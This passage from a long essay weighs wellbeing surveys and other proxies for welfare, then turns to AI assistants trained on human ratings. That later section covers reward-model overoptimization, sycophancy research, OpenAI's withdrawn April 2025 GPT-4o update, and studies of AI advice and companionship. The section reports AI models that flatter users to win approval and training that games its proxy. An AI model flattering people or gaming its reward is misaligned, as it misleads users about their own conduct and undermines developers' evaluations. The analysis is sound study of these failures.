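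Retention would still be a poor measure of welfare for the students who wish Instagram did not exist but use it every day only because everyone else does, and for people who return out of habit. A company that cared about these users would have to act on survey results even when doing so lowered retention, and keep doing so after it saw the financial losses. No platform has publicly reported doing this for long.

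## Whether wellbeing surveys are an adequate replacement

A platform that put wellbeing survey results ahead of retention would risk revenue on the assumption that people can sum up their lives in a number, and a government that put them ahead of growth would rely on the same assumption. Critics who say that platforms and governments acted too late assume that the surveys were good enough to act on.

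### What the surveys ask

Surveys of subjective wellbeing are about a person's whole life, unlike the item surveys that platforms use. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistical offices, divides them into three kinds, in which people evaluate their lives, report their feelings, or say whether what they do has a purpose.

| What people report | Typical question, answered from 0 to 10 | Theory of welfare it suits best |
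|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, by the ladder | If the top of a ladder is the best possible life for you and the bottom the worst, where do you stand? | Preference theory |
| Evaluation, by satisfaction | Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays? | Preference theory |
| Feelings | How happy did you feel yesterday? How anxious? | Hedonism |
| Purpose | How worthwhile are the things you do in your life? | Objective-list theory, in part |

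The psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced the ladder question in 1965. The polling firm Gallup now asks it in more than 140 countries, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers.

Asking people about their day and asking them about their life as a whole can give different results. A mother with a three-week-old baby might report an exhausted, anxious day and still rate her life 9 out of 10. Neither answer covers her health or friendships. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and others.

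### From research tool to official statistic

Americans have answered a recurring survey question about happiness since 1972, but for decades the data mainly interested academics. Britain's statistical office began asking large samples about satisfaction, purpose, happiness and anxiety in April 2011. When the OECD published its first guidelines in 2013, few of its members officially collected such data. By 2023 nearly 90% of them asked about life satisfaction, most every year. The OECD (2025) has since cut its core set of questions to three.

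Britain now publishes 59 measures of national wellbeing every year and seven headline measures every quarter. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), released in September, lists the share of people with low life satisfaction alongside GDP per head. GDP per head had risen, and people's ratings of their own health had got worse. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, though the earlier figure dates from the pandemic.

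UK Treasury guidance from 2021 lets officials value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, lasting a year, at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Suppose a scheme costs £1.2 million and makes 200 people half a point more satisfied for a year. The benefit is £1.3 million, which exceeds the cost, but at the bottom of the range it is only £1 million and the scheme fails. Officials don't have to use this method, so the Treasury has at most partially adopted wellbeing surveys.

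### Evidence that the answers carry information

People often change their survey answers when little in their lives has changed. In 2005 Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women the same questions two weeks apart, and their life satisfaction answers correlated at only about 0.6. This unreliability makes a single answer a poor measure of one person, but it matters much less for an average. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and 40% of the variance is noise, the noise will typically shift the average score of 1,000 people by only about 0.04 points.

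Errors that push everyone in the same direction don't average out. In early 2009 Gallup asked a random half of its American respondents about politics just before the ladder question. The economist Angus Deaton found that this lowered their average score by more than half a point, almost as much as losing a job lowers one person's score. The OECD therefore recommends putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income or politics. People also tend to give lower scores online than by phone or in person, so a country that moves its survey online may seem to become less happy.

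Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether survey answers predict what people do, using surveys that followed the same people for decades in Britain, Germany and Australia. People who gave a low score to their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go into hospital by the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single score predicted the event better than a set of facts about the person, such as income, education and employment. But the margin was often tiny. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation.

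Even if scores are good because they predict choices, economists who studied only the choices would miss people who are unhappy and can't leave. These people may be trapped by a mortgage or a sick parent, and their behaviour would suggest that all is well. A more serious objection to relying on the scores is that Kaiser and Oswald studied satisfaction with parts of life, not life as a whole. For overall ratings, Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes a study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

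Life satisfaction also responds to major events as one would expect. Using a German survey that had followed people for 15 years, Richard Lucas and his colleagues found that those who lost their jobs became less satisfied and, on average, had not fully recovered even after finding new work. Widowed people took about eight years to get back near their earlier level. Passing moods could not produce such a long and regular pattern.

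### Adaptation, rescaling and the picture of a ladder

The slow recovery of widowed people raises an old objection to these surveys, which is that a widow's score may return to normal because she feels well again or because she has come to expect less. The economist Amartya Sen worried about very poor people who learn to be content with little. A hedonist would say their contentment is real and the score is right, while an objective-list theorist would say they are worse off than the score suggests. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the same difficulty for policy, because institutions shape people's aspirations as well as their circumstances. For example, a school that encouraged girls to expect a career might leave them less satisfied than one that taught them not to expect one.

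A separate problem is that people may change how they use the scale, which would mislead a hedonist too. Prati and Senik (2024), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, distinguish this rescaling from adaptation. People who adapt to an improvement end up feeling no better, whereas people who rescale do feel better but use the numbers differently, so a life they would have rated 8 in 1960 gets a 6 today. Scores might then be useful for comparing countries in the same year but not for following one country over time.

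Asking people to rate their past lives may reveal whether they have changed how they use the scale. Suppose Americans rated their lives 6 on average in both 1960 and 1965. If people in 1965 also rated their 1960 lives 5 on average, then by their 1965 standard their lives had improved by a point. Using a model based on past and present ratings, Prati and Senik conclude that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, on a par with GDP and health.

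This correction depends on people remembering accurately, and anyone who believes in progress may remember the past as worse than it was. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* proposes a method that doesn't rely on memory. If each point on the scale now covers a larger difference in happiness, the same major life event should move people's scores less than it did decades ago.

The wording of the question also affects how people interpret it. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, gave 1,581 British adults either the ladder question or one of four variants, then asked what the top of the scale meant to them. Words about power and money made up 17.3% of the descriptions of the ladder. The share was 11.3% when the researchers removed the ladder from the question, and 7% when they also removed "bottom" and "top". Fewer than a third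 of the people who saw the ladder wanted to be at the top.

Most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, so the ladder question is about more than wealth. But much of the evidence that richer countries are happier comes from this question, and its wording may account for part of that link.

### How rescaling can reverse a ranking

Even if everyone uses a scale in the same way, the distances between its points are unknown. Suppose people in two towns rate their happiness on such a scale.

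| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers score 0, 5 and 10 | Average if they score 0, 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 10% | 80% | 10% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Burton | 30% | 30% | 40% | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Burton is happier if "pretty happy" lies halfway up the scale, but Ashby is happier if it lies anywhere above 6. We can't tell from the answers alone where it lies. Some comparisons don't depend on this. If only 10% of people in Burton were "not too happy" and 50% were "pretty happy", Burton would be happier wherever "pretty happy" lay, because no more of its people than Ashby's would have given the lowest answer and more would have given the highest.

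*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) describes a more basic problem, which is that two people who both answer "pretty happy" may not be equally happy. Economists often assume that underlying happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and estimate its mean and spread from the answers. Suppose one group has an estimated mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group seems happier, but the answers fit equally well if happiness is the exponential of these values, and in that case the second group has the higher mean.

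But underlying happiness has no natural unit, so an economist could replace each value x with eˣ. This keeps everyone in the same order but treats differences near the top as larger. If x follows a bell curve, the average of eˣ is e^(mean + variance/2). This average is about 2.01 for the first group and 2.05 for the second, so the second group now seems happier.

If happiness, x, is normally distributed in two groups, an economist can reverse which group has the higher average by changing the scale, unless the spreads are exactly equal. Multiplying x by c multiplies the difference between the means by c, but the difference between the variances by c². If the more varied group starts behind, converting x to eᶜˣ with a large enough c therefore puts it ahead. If it starts ahead, using −e⁻ᶜˣ stretches the bottom of the scale, and a large enough c puts it behind. Bond and Lang looked at nine prominent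 areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in all of them. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look at indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness.

Bond and Lang prove that a reversal is possible, but not that people use the scale in the way a reversal requires. Kaiser and Oswald's results give some reason to doubt that they do. If going from 3 to 4 were a much bigger improvement than going from 7 to 8, it should also reduce people's chance of leaving their jobs by much more, but that chance fell fairly evenly as scores rose. This isn't conclusive, because it assumes that the chance of leaving also falls evenly as true satisfaction rises. If it doesn't, that unevenness could cancel out unevenness in how people use the scale.

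Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then move sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. They summarized the answers in an index that is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17. They got similar results with other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height. The order of Ashby and Burton reverses at 0.2 on this index, so typical scale use would narrowly preserve it.

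Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About a quarter of the results could change direction under a plausible spacing of the points on the response scale, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. The directions of the effects of unemployment and income were fairly robust, but their relative sizes were not. So a government can be fairly sure that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less sure how much extra income would make up for it. That weakens any attempt to use the effect of income to put a price on life satisfaction.

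Averages also require that one person's 7 means roughly the same as another's. Robbins excluded this kind of comparison from economics in 1932, and surveys rely on it without proof that it is valid.

### The Easterlin paradox

Surveys provide much of the evidence that national income was a bad proxy for welfare, so doubts about the survey scale also affect the case against national income. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. He had data over time only for the United States.

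*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the modern version of the paradox. At any one time, richer people and countries are happier on average, but over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster don't become happier faster. One explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's, so a rise that everyone gets makes nobody feel better off.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. They found that satisfaction rose over time in growing countries by about as much as the differences between rich and poor countries would predict. In Japan, which had looked like a clear case of the paradox, the survey's questions had changed several times, and satisfaction had risen with income while the questions stayed the same. They accepted that the United States was an exception. In 2012 they and Daniel Sacks reported finding no income above which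 more money stops mattering, as Reason's *More Money Does Buy More Happiness* recounts.

The two sides disagree partly about which data count. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so over a few years it tends to move with the economy. O'Connor therefore wants series long enough to cover a full business cycle. O'Connor and Easterlin also put the ex-communist countries whose surveys began only after the collapse in a separate analysis, because growth there was partly a recovery. Both choices are reasonable, but the result seems sensitive to such choices. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* reports that the Easterlin paradox largely disappears if one more country counts as a transition economy, or if the data run to 2020 instead of 2019. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, analysed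 118 series of at least 20 years and found a considerable correlation between growth and happiness.

O'Connor answers that any effect of growth on happiness is too small to matter. Easterlin and O'Connor used data from up to 123 countries, and even their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth each year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. But a country that grew by an extra percentage point a year for a century would end up about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so the estimate implies a gain of about 0.7 points for each doubling of income.

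For comparison, *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) finds that doubling income is associated with a score about 0.3 points higher among otherwise similar people. The surveys use slightly different questions, but if Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate were right, growth would raise happiness at least as much as the gap between rich and poor people suggests, and there would be no paradox. Easterlin and O'Connor's case has to rest on their smaller estimates and on the lack of a statistically reliable relationship between growth and happiness.

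Oparina and colleagues take a middle position. In poor countries, they find that income raises happiness both between countries and over time. In rich countries, it has no clear separate effect once they control for factors such as health and social support. But growth helps pay for health care, so controlling for health may hide part of growth's effect.

Income therefore looks like a reasonable proxy for life satisfaction in poor countries and a weaker one in rich countries. If Prati and Senik are right, the flat American trend is weaker evidence against using income than it seems, because respondents changed how they used the survey's scale. Even with rescaling, surveys can detect some lasting changes. O'Connor points out that average happiness rose over long periods in most countries and fell in others.

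### What happens when scores become targets

Governments have talked a lot about wellbeing, but few officials have had much to gain from a high score. Bhutan's 2008 constitution commits the state to pursuing Gross National Happiness. The country's official index combines 33 indicators in nine areas, including sleep, schooling and community life, and officials have screened draft policies against a similar list. Life satisfaction is only a small part of the index, so Bhutan has mostly tested an objective list of things considered good for people.

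A survey average also leaves out people who are no longer in the country. More than 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled Bhutan or were forced out in the early 1990s, before its national happiness surveys began. A government judged by its residents' average happiness could improve its score by driving unhappy people away.

New Zealand's government called its 2019 budget a "wellbeing budget". Ministries had to explain how their proposals would affect people's wellbeing, and mental health services received a large funding increase. But ministers chose the priorities themselves, and no official's pay depended on a survey. The government elected in 2023 dropped the label. Journalists still follow the international ranking, and Pundit's *Don't Worry; Be Happy* complains that they reduced the 2026 World Happiness Report to the news that New Zealand had come 11th. The ranking uses Gallup surveys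 of only about 1,000 people per country each year, so a typical annual average has a margin of error of about 0.12 points, enough to change a country's rank.

Satisfaction surveys in universities and hospitals have faced more pressure than wellbeing surveys. In 2008 someone recorded staff at Kingston University in London telling psychology students to give high ratings in a national survey, because a bad result would make employers think less of their degrees. The body that ran the survey removed the department from that year's results. The students also stood to gain from a good score, so the staff didn't need to threaten them. Homeowners could have a similar reason to overstate their happiness if their town's score affected house prices.

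Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has linked some hospital payments to a patient survey since 2012. The survey now affects about half a percent of a hospital's basic payments. Many doctors complained that questions about pain control pressured them to prescribe opioids. Medicare removed those questions from the payment formula, although it said it knew of no good evidence that they had done harm. The rest of the survey is still in use. Patients answer after they have gone home, which makes coaching harder, and the sums at stake are small.

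The patient survey has thus held up under mild pressure for over a decade. National surveys of life satisfaction have faced hardly any pressure, so their good record, like that of the Chicago census, is weak evidence that they would hold up under it.

### Nguyen's argument about value capture

A score could do harm even if everyone answered honestly. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who spent a European holiday with friends and refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. They probably never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship, but it was the only one of the three they had a clear number for.

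In what Nguyen calls "value capture", an institution or device offers a person a simpler version of her subtle or still developing values, usually a number. Then "the simplified version takes over", as he says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). He thinks the main problem is that institutions need a number that is easy to collect from many people and means the same thing everywhere, so it can't reflect what matters in one person's life. Someone who adopts it gains clarity and motivation but stops adjusting her values to her own circumstances.

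His main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants often had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools specialized in research and others in serving poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many governments also became preoccupied with their rank on the UN's Human Development Index, although the UN published it with a long explanation of how crude it was and no reward depended on a country's rank.

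Value capture is harder to detect than ordinary proxy failure, in which people still want what they wanted before and can see that they aren't getting it. Someone whose values have been captured by a number wants what the number measures, so she may be satisfied when it rises. If the couple with the trackers met their step targets every day, they might well give their lives a 9, and a life satisfaction survey would record their holiday as a success.

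Institutions can still use numbers. Nguyen accepts that people need simple targets, and he sees no value capture when someone uses a step count for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier, and drops it if she doesn't. Law school rankings can also help applicants who have no lawyers in the family to tell them which schools are good. A question about life satisfaction should be less dangerous than a step count because it lets people apply their own standards. The risk would grow if schools or employers began training people to raise their scores.

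### What evidence would show a survey to be adequate

A scale is easiest to test when researchers control the cause of the feeling it measures. *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* randomly assigned 330 healthy people to receive either only strong or only mild pain. A good measure should distinguish the two groups. Nobody can assign people good or bad lives, but governments sometimes hand out large benefits, such as housing vouchers, by lottery. If a survey shows that the winners' lives improved, and their health and later choices also suggest this, that would be good evidence for the survey. The tests for rescaling should also agree with one another. If people's memories imply that the scale has stretched but the measured effects of major life events haven't shrunk, at least one of the tests is wrong.

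A government could test whether a survey stays accurate when funding depends on it by tying part of the budget to residents' reported life satisfaction in a random half of its districts. The trial would have to last several years to expose any cheating. An independent office would run the survey in every district, keep track of people who moved away, and collect figures that are harder to fake, such as suicides and hospital admissions.

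If satisfaction and the other figures both improved more in the districts with money at stake, the survey would have passed. If only satisfaction improved more, coaching would be a likely explanation, though some real gains might not show up in the other figures. The office could also ask people at the start and the end what makes a life good. If their answers narrowed only where the score affected the budget, that would suggest value capture, even if satisfaction had risen.

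## AI assistants: approval as the proxy for welfare

Few governments have let much depend on survey responses. AI developers do, but their question is much narrower than one about life satisfaction. They show someone two answers to the same request and ask which is better.

### How ratings shape an assistant

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes several answers to each of many requests and people say which they prefer. Further training needs far more judgements than people could supply, so developers use these comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring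 answers more likely.

Reward models usually turn comparisons into scores using a rule called the Bradley–Terry model, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains. If answer A scores s points more than answer B, the rule implies that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Equal scores mean an even split. If 60% of people prefer A, it scores about 0.41 points more than B.

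Even a small preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to miss her sister's wedding after a quarrel. Before RLHF, the assistant flatters her 20% of the time and is candid otherwise, and 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer. During RLHF, developers usually penalize the assistant for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Each extra unit of weight on the score, relative to that penalty, multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5.

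| Weight on the score | How often the assistant flatters her |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

At the highest weight, the assistant nearly always flatters the user, even though two in five raters preferred candour. The reward model predicts the raters' preferences exactly, so the flattery doesn't come from an error in that model.

A rating records what someone thinks of an answer just after reading it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that ratings work well when people can judge success immediately, as when they asked for working code. But a rating can't show whether the woman called her sister the next week, or whether she still thought a year later that she had been right.

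### When more training made answers worse

A reward model can also fail to predict what raters think. Researchers at OpenAI studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every version of an assistant would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models to imitate its judgements, then optimized assistants against the imitations.

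The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. In one version of the experiment, a program wrote many answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest. The gold score followed the formula d(a − bd), where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the original model's. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1 when d is 2 and returns to 0 when d is 4. The imitation's scores fitted the same kind of formula with a much smaller b, so anyone who watched only those scores would have seen little sign that the gold score was falling.

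The peak changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict where it would occur. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, others later found a similar rise and fall with a method that trains an assistant directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

This is the regressional problem that the city council had with its youth programmes, taken far enough to do harm. Developers can reduce it by collecting more comparisons or stopping training earlier. But the gold model stood for raters' approval, not welfare, and the experiment shows that too much training can reduce even that approval. More comparisons would not help the woman who missed the wedding, because most raters did prefer the answer that flattered her.

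### Early warnings about sycophancy

Researchers call unjustified agreement or flattery by an AI model "sycophancy". In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published tests for it and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. That year Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reduced sycophancy by training models on simple artificial examples.

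So developers had a test and a partial remedy by the end of 2023, but the test was narrow. Early work mostly checked whether a model would agree with a stated claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model can pass such a test and still flatter people. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it has disagreed with their claim but still told them what they wanted to hear.

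### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

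OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

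The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then tested it partly by the same measure, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. This case closely fits Braganza's warning that harm stays hidden while people judge a system by its proxy.

OpenAI also had a better measure that it wasn't using in release decisions. In March 2025 it had published a four-week randomized trial with MIT's Media Lab, in which about 1,000 people answered questions about their loneliness, their dependence on the chatbot and how much they saw other people. In May, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

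### Aims and measures that can stop a release

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This aim doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular measure, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met it. The same is true of its January 2026 promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

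In its May account, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users looked good. It reported sycophancy scores when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Anthropic has published scores for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions, and Google described Gemini 3 as less sycophantic when it released the model in November 2025.

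A published score can't stop a release unless someone has decided in advance what score is too bad. OpenAI said it would weigh the numbers along with its testers' judgement. That is sensible when the tests are imperfect, but it means outsiders can't check whether the company has kept its promise.

These tests also grade a model's answers, not their effects on readers. They are good at catching faults that someone has already described. But a model that never flattered anyone could pass these tests and still leave its users lonelier or waste their time.

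### Why flattery wins ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

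The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the others got one that didn't.

| What participants reported | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the other |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
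| Quality of the chatbot's responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

Developers train on the kind of judgement shown in the third row. If users rate flattery as better advice, training on their ratings will produce more flattery, even if nobody at the company wants that. Asking users whether the chatbot was honest might not help, since many described the sycophantic version as objective or fair.

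The experiment is limited evidence about welfare. The other chatbot expressed disapproval of what people had done, so the results don't show how either chatbot compares with a neutral one. The "dependence" in the title is mostly people's stated intention to return after a single conversation. Someone who refuses to apologize harms the other person first, and whether she also harms herself depends on how much she needed the friendship, which the researchers didn't follow up.

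A flattering adviser may still be better than the alternatives. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts ranked AI advice above the most popular advice on Reddit for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

### Following advice without lasting gain

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a conversation with an AI ends. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group discussed their hobbies.

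Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Among people given advice that the researchers classed as high-stakes, the share was above 60%. But people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one index of wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. Advice-seekers scored slightly higher when the model had personal information about them than when it didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

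The control group also used AI, so the study shows only that advice was no better for wellbeing than a friendly chat with the same program. It doesn't show how either compares with talking to a friend or doing nothing. Participants also had only one 20-minute conversation. If someone took the model's advice to see a doctor about a mole, the benefit might not appear on any questionnaire three weeks later.

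Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings roughly one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't. A company that collected only those answers would conclude that its advice worked. But the researchers found the same gap between people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies and people who hadn't. People who act on advice may be more motivated, or more inclined to say that things have improved. A company would need a control group to notice this.

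### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

Most people use an assistant more than once, and their opinion of it can change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

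At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they wanted future AI companionship more than users of the cold versions did. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

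None of this had a detectable effect on participants' health. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error (0.05 standard deviations) narrow enough to exclude an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook for six weeks. But participants who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Comparison with a separate trial, in which people had only one conversation, suggests that the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. This evidence is weak because the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

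Developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when warmth appeals most. A rating from the fourth week would be a better guide at little extra cost. The wording of the question also matters. People rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful, so a developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to make the model warmer.

### The Character.AI panel

The longest of these studies followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey reported lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person.

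The researchers suggest that chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing human company, but their data fit other explanations equally well. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone whose friends had moved away might have become unhappy first and turned to a chatbot afterwards. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier doesn't rule this out, because the friends could have moved away during that year.

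Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, often because they had left the recruitment website. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure. The associations are small. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on later wellbeing through continued use, enough to move them from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Earlier use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

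The studies give stronger evidence that ratings overstate the benefits of AI advice and companionship than that either harms the average user. None was designed to follow people in a crisis, who may be at much greater risk. All except the Character.AI panel, which ran until May 2026, tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much newer ones.

### A mode trained on long-term wellbeing

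Anderson and colleagues propose that every major developer offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to turn it on, and could also choose the assistant's role, from a "concierge" that does what they ask to a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. Each time, the reassurance that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable, and the user will probably rate it well. After several weeks, the user may wish somebody had been franker.

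To train a model to do better, developers need a different signal. The easiest option that Anderson and colleagues suggest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view. A harder one is to build a program that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to ask users weeks later whether they regret their conversations, and to reward whole series of conversations that they don't regret.

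Each of these is also a proxy. An assistant could learn to end every reply by asking how the other person might feel, even when the question was irrelevant. Low regret is an especially risky target because it would reward an assistant for convincing people that they had never made a mistake. The flattered participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment became surer that they had been right, so they would probably report less regret than the others.

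### Sparse signals, paternalism and users who prefer approval

Critics of the proposal can point out that long-term outcomes are hard to learn from. A rating arrives in seconds and concerns a single answer, while a user's mood three weeks later depends on many things, most of which don't involve the assistant. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers would be noisy and collecting them could threaten privacy. They reply that developers already rely on unaudited measures, such as engagement, that also affect people's lives.

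The difficulty is much smaller if a developer only wants to choose between two versions of a model. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations reliably, it would need about 6,300 follow-up answers for each version. If one user in 20 replied, it would have to ask about 250,000 people in total, or one in 2,000 of those who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. People who reply may differ from those who don't, as in any survey. The delay also seems manageable, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Developers could therefore use long-term wellbeing to help decide which model to release well before anyone knows how to train models on it directly.

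A second objection is paternalism. Someone has to decide what counts as long-term wellbeing, and a user who wants sympathy may not welcome coaching. Making the mode optional answers much of this objection, but few people may choose it, just as few Instagram users chose to hide "like" counts. Those who most want an assistant to agree with them are probably the least likely to ask for one that argues. If developers made the mode the default, more people would use it, but the charge of paternalism would be harder to answer.

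Some users clearly prefer the more approving model. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, many users were upset and said they missed the older model's more human qualities (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*). OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. People who trust choices as a measure of welfare can argue that these users knew both models well and knew which was better for them.

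They may have been right, and a hedonist would count their distress against the change even if they were wrong. But Kirk and colleagues found that people can grow more attached to an assistant while enjoying it less, so attachment is weak evidence of benefit. OpenAI could have learned more by letting a random group keep GPT-4o for two months and then asking both groups how they were. If those who lost it were still worse off than those who kept it, the case for giving people what they approve of would be much stronger.

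### Dating the response to flattery and to lost wellbeing

The dates differ depending on whether the goal is to stop an assistant from flattering people or to make their lives go better.

| Event | Avoiding flattery | Users' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy comes under pressure | 2022: OpenAI releases assistants trained on people's preferences | 2022: the same |
| Someone states the gap | 2022: Perez and colleagues | By April 2025: OpenAI admits relying too much on short-term feedback |
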